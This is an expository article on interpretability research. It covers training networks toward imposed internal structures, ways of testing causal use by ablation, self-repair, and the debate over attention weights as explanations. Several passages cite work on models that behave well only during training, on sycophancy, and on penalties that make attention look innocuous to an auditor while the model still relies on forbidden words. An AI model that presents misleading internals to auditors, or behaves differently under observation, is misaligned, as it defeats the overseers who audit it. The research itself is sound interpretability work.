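# Training Neural Networks to Have an Expected Internal Structure, and Whether They Use It

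## How a network can have a structure without using it

The designers of a neural network choose its layout and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the outputs are. A training algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of weights to reduce the loss. Nothing in this procedure makes the resulting computation easy for a person to follow, so some designers train networks toward an internal pattern that people already understand. They may train a language model's attention to focus on grammatically related words, force most of the model's connections to zero, or tie one internal unit to one concept. An *imposed structure* is a pattern of this kind, which the designer specifies and the training rewards or enforces.

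A network can contain an imposed structure but compute its output by other means. A network makes *causal use* of a component for some behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour as expected from the component's supposed role. A unit that tracks a concept perfectly may still fail this test. In that case, information about the concept reaches the output along a *bypass*, which is any route outside the imposed structure.

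The usual alternative is to train the network first and then work out what it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that this analysis is often incomplete because it can find one internal pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. They also argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are weak against a model that behaves well only during training. If the parts of a model had known roles, people could read and audit it more easily, and an engineer could correct one behaviour by changing one part. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, provides some evidence for this last benefit. Oskin trained a small language model whose units had to settle near "on" or "off", and found that edits in its deep layers were 50 to 184 times more local than in a conventional network.

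All of these benefits depend on the network using the structure to produce its output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines a method as intrinsic only if its readable components lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly changes the output. An auditor can't learn how an output arose by reading a unit that had no influence on it, and an engineer can't change the output by editing that unit.

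### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, called the *residual stream*, as a communication channel. Later layers can read what earlier layers wrote, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

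Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, and both only add. With h for the stream entering the layer, the update is

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that the blocks have added so far.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at position i encodes what kind of information is relevant there, the key at position j encodes what kind is available there, and the value holds the content for the head to carry across. The head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each j, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1.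 These numbers are the *attention weights* aᵢⱼ. The head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and f multiplies it by the value matrix and a further output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues emphasise, the choice of which positions a head reads from is separate from the choice of what it carries. Attention weights describe only the former.

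An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are its units, or neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention heads bring features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to one position, and an MLP there combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

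Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. In the common "pre-norm" arrangement, it rescales the copy of the residual stream that each block reads and leaves the stream itself unchanged. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) gives the equations for this arrangement.

### Three ways to impose a structure

Training toward an internal pattern usually means minimising a sum:

L = L_task + λR

Here L_task measures errors in the output. R is a *structural penalty* that depends on internal quantities such as attention weights or activations, and λ sets how much task performance the designer will give up for a lower R. A designer who wants a head to follow a target pattern tᵢⱼ could choose R = Σ(aᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ)². This is a *soft penalty* because training can balance the two terms instead of fully minimizing R.

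A *hard architectural limit* is a constraint on the network that no setting of the weights can break. The designer can impose one by deleting connections, capping how many can be active, or sending the prediction through a narrow layer.

An *intervention loss* penalises a network when changing one of its internal parts doesn't affect the output as the part's supposed role predicts. To compute this loss, the training procedure sets the part to a chosen value and runs the rest of the network.

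One model can combine all of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a layer of concept units between the transformer and the output matrix. Soft penalties push these units' activations toward labels for more than 33,000 named concepts. The architecture puts the concept layer on the path to every prediction. A later training phase injects a concept's vector into the model and applies a loss if the matching unit stays off or the output does not shift toward words that express the concept.

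### Two paths to one output

A very small model shows how a soft penalty can succeed on its own terms and still leave the structure idle. Suppose the correct output is c, a variable that the designer understands, and the network computes

y = w₁s + w₂r

where s is the unit under the penalty and r is some other internal quantity. The penalty is R = (s − c)², and training has brought it to zero, so s equals c on every input. The penalty does not involve r, and r happens to carry c as well. The output is then (w₁ + w₂)c, and the task loss (y − c)² is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1.

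| w₁ | w₂ | Task loss | Structural penalty | Output with s set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5c |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9c |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | c |

The last column shows the effect of an ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Removing s lowers the output by w₁c. The output loses all of its value at w₁ = 1 and a tenth of it at w₁ = 0.1. A plot of s against c is the same perfect line in every row.

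A larger λ does not help, because R is already zero in every row. The split between w₁ and w₂ depends on details the designer never specified. If s and r both equal c throughout training, plain gradient descent gives w₁ and w₂ identical updates, so their difference never changes. Weights that start at 0 and 0.8 therefore finish at 0.1 and 0.9. Weight decay, a common extra term that penalises the sum of the squared weights, pushes them towards an even split.

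Real tasks often make the network more likely to use the bypass. Suppose the correct output is c + d, where d is useful information that the designer left out and that varies independently of c, and suppose r carries c + d. Then the task loss is zero only when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The unit s still matches c exactly, but the output does not depend on s.

Concept models with a side channel can use their named concepts or bypass them, because the predictor also receives an unlabelled vector. Gao and colleagues describe these models as giving up some fidelity to the structure in exchange for capability. How much they give up depends on the task and the predictor. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) reports that expressive models can reach high accuracy without relying on the side channel when the concepts suffice for the task. On a digit-addition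 task where the concepts did suffice, models with only a linear route from concepts to answer were either very accurate but uninterpretable or interpretable but very inaccurate. A model can therefore rely on the side channel because its route from concepts to answer is too weak, even when the concepts contain everything the task requires.

The other ways of imposing structure remove the tie in the original example. A hard limit that deletes r leaves w₁ = 1 as the only solution. Training with an intervention loss can replace s with c′, the value from a different input, and penalize any output other than c′. The output is then w₁c′ + w₂c, which differs from c′ by w₂(c′ − c) when the weights sum to 1, so the loss reaches zero only at w₂ = 0. However, deleting r lowers accuracy if the task needs d, and the intervention loss requires the designer to know the right output after the swap.

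A penalty on a quantity constrains that quantity and leaves the paths around it free. It may not even secure the quantity in the form that the designer had in mind. Oskin wanted each unit's value v, which lies between 0 and 1, to sit close to one end or the other, and penalised v(1 − v). If v has mean μ and variance var across inputs, the average penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − var

A useful detector that is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A unit stuck at 1 on every input also has zero penalty, although it carries no information. In the trained model, most units got stuck, and only 2% of units in the MLP layers were still both decisive and responsive to the input. Adding a loss on units with too little variance raised this share to 25%, and also changing the architecture raised it to 78%. These results come from single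 training runs of a 125-million-parameter model, but both kinds of unit have zero penalty in a model of any size.

### Bypasses in a transformer

The quantity r has many counterparts in a transformer. The most general is the residual stream, because a residual connection runs around every attention and MLP block (*KnowledgeDebugger*, 2026). Information in the stream before a penalised block is still there after it. One path skips every layer and runs straight from the embedding to the output matrix, so no penalty on a head affects it. Elhage and colleagues show that this direct path can encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

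Steerling-8B deliberately includes such a bypass. Its concept layer splits the stream vector h into a part built from named concepts, a part built from unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and a leftover, defined as h minus the other two. The three parts always add up to h, so the split alone doesn't restrict the model. Madsen and colleagues use the term "residual domination" for the danger that the model may predict mostly from the leftover even though the decomposition is exact. They counter this by randomly dropping the leftover during training and adding losses that shrink it. They also tried removing the leftover entirely, but kept it because the model became less capable without it.

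Over pretraining, the share of the output scores' magnitude that came from the two concept parts rose from 0.62 to 0.85. This share measures the relative size of terms in a sum, which is weak evidence that the model will respond properly when someone changes a concept. To test the response directly, the team injected concept vectors into a late checkpoint, and roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such injections during pretraining. In a trial run with the intervention losses added, the model activated the target concept in a single injection step, and its benchmark scores were essentially unchanged.

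Other heads can carry the same information as a penalised head. BERT-base, an early language model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and each head adds its output to the residual stream independently. If a penalty makes one head attend from a verb to its subject, the other 143 can still carry the same information, and a later layer can read it from any of them.

MLP layers cannot bring in information from other positions, but they can transform what is already at a position and add facts stored in their own weights. A penalty on attention does not restrict either ability. MLP layers may also undo what a head has done. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads delete information from the residual stream by writing its negative. If so, a head could deliver exactly the expected content and a later layer could erase it.

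Vector size matters because a head's output depends on the attention weight multiplied by the vector it applies to. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that BERT gives large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment, but the vectors there are so small that they contribute little. The rank correlation between weight and vector size for that token was −0.69. A penalty that lowers or raises attention weights can therefore leave the flow of information largely unchanged if the vectors grow or shrink to compensate.

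Penalties on activations have the same weakness. Oskin points out that a penalty on an unbounded value is ineffective if the output weights are unconstrained, since the network can halve the value and double the weight that multiplies it. Layer normalization allows a broader version of this, because if every vector added to the residual stream shrinks by the same factor, each block still receives the same normalized input.

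Information can also mix between positions before the layer that the designer measures. A head in the fifth layer reads the stream after four layers of attention, when the vector at a position also holds information about other tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet are", an early head can copy the plural number of "keys" into the stream at "cabinet". A later head can then place all of its attention weight on "cabinet" and still receive the number of "keys". A penalty on the later layer's attention to "keys" would be at its minimum, but the verb would still agree with its subject.

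## How to test whether a network uses a component

Researchers test whether a network's output depends on a component by changing the component and measuring how the output changes. If ablating the component changes the network's behaviour, the component mattered in some way, but this shows causal use only if the change also fits the component's supposed role.

### What to put in the component's place

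*Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero. This removes both the information the component carries and any constant it adds on every input. Suppose a head always adds 3 to the input of an MLP unit, and the unit switches on when its input exceeds 2. Zeroing the head turns the unit off and may ruin the prediction, even though the head carried no information about the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, warn that an ablation can "break" later neurons in this way. A large effect may therefore mean only that later layers received an input that never occurred in training.

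*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. If the output varies around 3, the 3 stays and only the variation is removed. However, the average may be a value that the component never naturally produces. For example, a unit that is always 0 or 1 could be set to 0.5.

*Counterfactual ablation* replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. The network does produce this value, though perhaps never in combination with the rest of the current input. If researchers pick the other input at random, the method is called resample ablation, and its results are noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements.

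A matched pair of inputs gives a more precise test. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", which differ slightly but have different answers. If a head supplies the grammatical number of the subject, then replacing its value on "The key" with its value on "The keys" should change the verb from "is" to "are". This is an *interchange intervention*, which some training methods also use as a loss. It comes closest to testing causal use because it checks the direction of the change as well as its size. It can't test for anything the two inputs share, so a pair that differs only in number can't reveal a component that tracks tense.

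Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Let a be a unit's activation on the original input and a′ its activation on the matched opposite. Their midpoint is m and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint of its activations on the two inputs, and −1 swaps in the opposite value. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which moves the activation further in the "false" direction than the false statement does. For a unit that alternates between 3 and −3, setting it to zero gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation can therefore apply different doses to different units.

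The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. Han and colleagues got similar results from counterfactual, mean and zero ablation when they removed the 0.1% of neurons most important for a task. Such agreement is worth reporting because a result that appears under only one replacement may come from the replacement itself.

### Testing where a head attends

An ordinary ablation removes both a head's choice of positions and the content it carries from them. Researchers can remove only the choice by replacing the head's attention weights with uniform ones. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives the formula for a model that reads from left to right. With positions numbered from 0, position i gives weight 1/(i + 1) to itself and each earlier position. The fourth token, for example, gives 0.25 to each of the first four tokens. The head still passes on an average of their content, so a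 behaviour that survives this test may still depend on the head.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied this test to Geneformer, a transformer for gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting which genes respond when researchers suppress another gene. Making attention uniform in the top five heads left the score at 0.704, and doing so in the top ten gave 0.703. Removing the top 50 heads had no significant effect, but removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697. The heads with the expected pattern thus seemed to matter less than random ones.

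Kendiukhov also checked that the interventions had changed the model's internal representations, which rules out the possibility that they did nothing. However, removing all of layer 14's heads, or the MLP in layer 15, gave a score of exactly 0.704, the same as for attention weights read at layer 13. If the ablated runs were also scored at layer 13, removing components from later layers could not have affected the result.

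In their *pattern-preserving ablation*, Olsson and colleagues first run the model normally and record every attention pattern. They then rerun it with one head's output set to zero, forcing all heads to use the recorded patterns. The ablation can therefore change the information later heads move, but not where they attend. In a model without MLPs, each head is linear once its pattern is fixed, so this procedure subtracts exactly the terms that pass through the ablated head, apart from rescaling by layer normalization.

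This precision has a drawback, which *induction heads* illustrate. These heads continue repeated sequences: if "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", they raise the score of "B". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the position after it. The induction head then attends to the position that follows an earlier "A" and copies the token there. The previous-token head works by influencing where the induction head attends, so an ablation that preserves attention patterns would hide most of its contribution.

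A more specific test replaces a head's attention with an idealized pattern that a person has written down. The usual score is the share of the ablation damage that the pattern undoes:

share recovered = (L_removed − L_ideal) / (L_removed − L_original)

Each L is the model's loss in one condition. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported such a test in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models without MLPs, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches of the form "A B … A" recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 percentage points. This left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even though the head's role was unusually well understood.

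The test keeps the head's learned values, so a high score supports the description of where the head attends but doesn't show what information the head passes on. The score also means little if removing the head barely changes the loss, because the score's denominator is that change and is then close to zero.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, encountered this second problem on a larger scale. They had a language model write Python programs that predict attention patterns from text, then substituted the programs for attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by as little as 16%. But in TinyLlama, the programs did no better than zeroing the same heads until about a quarter of the model's heads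 had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many of the best-fitting heads put most of their attention weight on the first token and can be removed with little effect.

Replacing heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced, far more than zeroing them did. A wrong pattern feeds misleading content to later layers, so the damage it causes doesn't show that the model needed the right pattern. In a fair test, an idealized pattern has to do better than zeroing as well as better than a wrong pattern.

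### Self-repair

Early pruning studies found that networks can perform nearly as well at test time without most of their attention heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed a large share of heads at test time without a significant loss of performance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, learned gates that switch heads off, and removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model. Its score fell by only 0.15 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The heads with specialized roles were pruned last. These results don't show whether the removed heads helped during learning, or whether the intact network uses them.

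A network may use a head and still lose little when the head disappears, because later components can change their output in response. This is *self-repair*. To measure it, researchers compare two quantities. The head's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct token, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* of removing it is the change in that logit after all later components have responded. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. Using the formula of Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*,

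self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect = −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5

Later components made good 1.5 of the lost 2.0, or 75%. Two quite different networks could produce these numbers:

| | Head's direct effect | Later component before removal | Sum before | Later component after removal | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Counterweight | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

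In the first network, another component takes over when the head is removed, so the total effect of 0.5 understates the head's role in the intact network. In the second, a later component was already cancelling most of the head's output and stops when the head is removed, so 0.5 accurately measures the head's net contribution.

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a seven-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. When they ablated a whole attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also suppressed the model's preferred token less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, so dropout can't explain these responses.

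Rushing and Nanda found the same repair when they removed single attention heads from models of several families running on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

They also found a cause that involves no other head or MLP. The final layer normalization divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

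Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 100% of high-effect tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. They suggest either freezing the normalization factor or avoiding zero ablation.

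It is still unclear how much of self-repair comes from backups and how much from counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing counterweights explain it. They reasoned that a backup would stay at rest until some threshold and then rise, while a counterweight would respond in proportion to the dose, so they varied the dose gradually in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded reliably and linearly, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. But they had picked directions with a visible link to words for truth and falsity, so these counts don't describe whole networks.

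Their estimate for layer normalization is also lower, at most 4.5% of the response, while Rushing and Nanda found that it offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The tasks and measures differ, and Rushing and Nanda treat their own figure as a rough indication. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both mechanisms in one model. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying weakened until they barely suppressed it.

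### Removal effects that do not add up

Ablating components one at a time can be misleading about their joint effect, even when each measurement is accurate. Suppose two heads each output 1, and removing a head sets its output to 0. If the network takes the larger output, removing either head changes nothing, but removing both reduces the result from 1 to 0. If the network multiplies the outputs, removing either head reduces the result to 0, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. An experimenter therefore can't determine from single-head effects alone how much of a behaviour the heads explain together.

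The relation can even change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows Pythia-14M as it learns to use context to pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. It focuses on two heads in layer 3 whose attention to the disambiguating word rose most sharply as performance improved. At training step 2,000, removing both heads did much more damage to that layer's representations than removing either one. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both, so the other head contributed little once the first was gone, even if its attention pattern made it look important.

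Restoring heads can have effects as uneven as removing them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 sets of heads whose removal impairs a model's language. With a set removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly. Restoring all the removed heads raised the median to 8, and restoring only the best single head among those tested raised it to 5.5. In the sets with several heads, no head produced the target impairment alone, but the search guaranteed this by adding heads only when no single one was enough.

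Redundancy also means that a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They added eight directions associated with flattery to the residual stream of a neutral run and recovered 0.98 of the behavioural shift. Removing such directions from a flattering run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, after they subtracted the effect of random directions. The directions were sufficient for the behaviour, but the model had other ways to produce it.

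Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, so experimenters need a way to choose groups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores how well the directions one component writes to the residual stream align with those another reads. Grouping heads by these scores put all five known induction heads in one cluster, and removing that cluster reduced the model's in-context copying by 94.7%. The cluster also contained other heads, so this figure does not measure the effect of the five alone.

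### Faults in the experiment

An ablation can also fail because the code removes the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small. The code was meant to zero one head's output, but it zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after a matrix had mixed the heads' outputs together, so the slice contained contributions from every head. Huang moved the ablation to before the mixing and compared the two versions on a copying task. Across 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version still changed the model's output, so checking that the ablation had some effect would not have revealed the error.

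A poorly chosen metric can hide real effects. GPT-2 small scored 0% on Huang's addition task, so accuracy could not fall. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where a head could matter a great deal without changing the top answer. For example, if the probability of the correct token drops from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy stays the same, but log-probability falls by 0.55. Huang therefore ranked heads by log-probability.

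Removing a component can also appear to improve the ability being measured. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the improvement in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Removing a head that was not an induction head usually appeared to increase this improvement. Their explanation is that a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

Even an accurate measurement needs comparisons, because removing almost anything does some harm. Huang used half of the copying examples to choose five heads and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen five, so these heads clearly mattered for copying.

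The evidence that these heads mattered for copying in particular is weak. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a gap at least as large. In a larger rerun, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched it. The heads may do something that every task needs, which would fit with four of the five being in the first two layers. Han and colleagues found much better evidence of specific roles. In six models, removing the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain (such as language or social reasoning), but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

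### A protocol for judging claims of use

Strong evidence that a network uses an imposed structure would come from an experiment that follows these steps:

1. State beforehand which behaviour should change, in which direction, and which behaviours should stay the same.
2. Verify that the code changes the named component and nothing else in the same layer.
3. Use a graded measure with room to move both ways, and choose components on different data from those used to test them.
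4. Insert the component's value from a matched input and check that the output moves as its role predicts. Repeat with mean ablation, and treat an effect that appears only under zero ablation as doubtful.
5. Compare the effect with that of random components of the same kind, number and layer, and with the effect on an unrelated task.
6. For an attention pattern, substitute the idealized version and require it to do better than removing the head.
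7. If the effect is small, measure the component's direct effect and remove likely substitutes together with it before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

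## Attention weights as explanations, and penalties that lower them without removing reliance

Many researchers have treated attention weights as an explanation of a model's output, though some began to dispute this in 2019. In a heat map that shades each word of a text by its weight, the darkest words look like the reasons for the prediction. If the weights did explain the output, a penalty that moved attention away from a word would also stop the model from relying on that word. One group later trained models with such a penalty.

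The early experiments mostly used classifiers built on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a vector, the hidden state, at each position. The usual choice was a BiLSTM, which reads in both directions, so each hidden state can hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives position t a weight αₜ and adds up the states:

h_α = Σₜ αₜhₜ

A final layer turns h_α into the prediction.

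### Changing the weights of a trained model

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

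For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared the attention ranking of the words with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while attention stays fixed. The other used the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged only 0.37. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised it to about 0.65. In a task on types of anaemia, the same replacement raised τ from about 0.42 to 0.81. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the mismatch, because a heat map shows each weight on a word, but the model applies it to a hidden state that other words have influenced.

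For the second test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction the same. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

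Such alternatives are easy to find because different sets of weights can give the same score. Suppose three hidden states would contribute 1, 2 and 3 to the score if each had all the weight. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a score of 2, although they fall on entirely different words. A long review allows far more such combinations. If the BiLSTM has also copied the same evidence into every state, so that each would contribute 2, every set of weights gives 2.

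The predictions did depend on the weights in some cases. When a model detected diabetes in a hospital record, shuffling its attention weights changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that indicate the diagnosis with high precision.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the less demanding question of whether attention weights rank the hidden states correctly by importance, leaving aside how those states relate to the words. They set one weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, so weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 became 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84–90% of test documents, neither removal changed the model's decision, even though these models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

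They then removed states in ranked order, highest first, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. Without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often stayed the same until most of the attention was gone. It changed much sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. A recurrent encoder seems to spread the evidence so widely that no small group of positions is essential.

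### Weights that a model learns to produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with gradients and deletion, but they objected to the experiments with substitute weights. An attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and chose new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a heat map can be one valid explanation among several, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

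They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with uniform attention weights. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned attention barely helps on such a task, so shuffling the weights can show little about whether attention explains the model's predictions. On diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention helped more.

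They then trained a second model to match the first model's predictions with different attention. For each text, its loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model and b the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, and KL grows as their attention distributions diverge. One set of model weights now had to work for every text, which removed most of the freedom in the earlier search.

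The new models still largely succeeded. On IMDb, one reached an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with an average attention distance of 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. On diabetes records, F1 held at 0.775 when the distance was 0.409 but dropped to 0.645 when it was 0.693. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) summarises the experiment as showing that attention can't change significantly without affecting performance, which fits the diabetes task at large distances but not the IMDb result. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such alternatives exist for some tasks, and that the earlier search exaggerated how easily attention can change.

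Another test supports the view that ordinary attention weights contain real information. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied to it. On IMDb, it scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights, and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore favoured words that are informative on their own.

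This doesn't establish that the BiLSTM relied on those words in the way the heat map suggests. The model with the altered attention still scored 0.905, although the same weights were a poor guide for a network without context. The most likely explanation is that the altered model's hidden states held information from words elsewhere in the review, so it could attend to an uninformative word and still receive that information.

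### Convincing and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation should do. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that several heat maps can all be plausible. The existence of alternatives therefore doesn't count against a plausible explanation, though it is a serious objection to the claim that one heat map faithfully shows why the model made its prediction.

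People's judgements can show only that an explanation is plausible. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, describes an experiment in which people judged whether the three words a model attended to most were relevant to its prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, but they had no access to the model's computation. A heat map that highlights "terrible" in a bad review would convince most readers even if the model had used the star rating at the end of the review.

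*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. An implausible heat map at least gives people a reason to check further. The next experiment produced models whose attention weights were plausible but unfaithful.

### A penalty on attention to chosen words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, picked a set of "impermissible" words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and penalised attention to them. Let m be the total attention weight on those words. The penalty is

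R = −λ log(1 − m)

At m = 0.992, the penalty is −λ log(0.008), or about 4.83λ. At m = 0.008, it is −λ log(0.992), or about 0.008λ. Its slope, λ/(1 − m), is 125λ at the first value and still about λ at the second, so training keeps pushing the attention weight towards zero even when little is left.

In a transformer, the penalty can be either the average or the maximum of the penalties on the individual attention heads. If one of 12 heads puts 0.9 of its attention on pronouns and the others put none there, the average is about 0.19λ and the maximum is 2.30λ. Pruthi and colleagues included the maximum version because an auditor might inspect the heads one at a time.

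This is an ordinary structural penalty. A designer who wanted a hiring model to ignore gender might add the same term in good faith, see low attention weights, and conclude that the penalty had worked.

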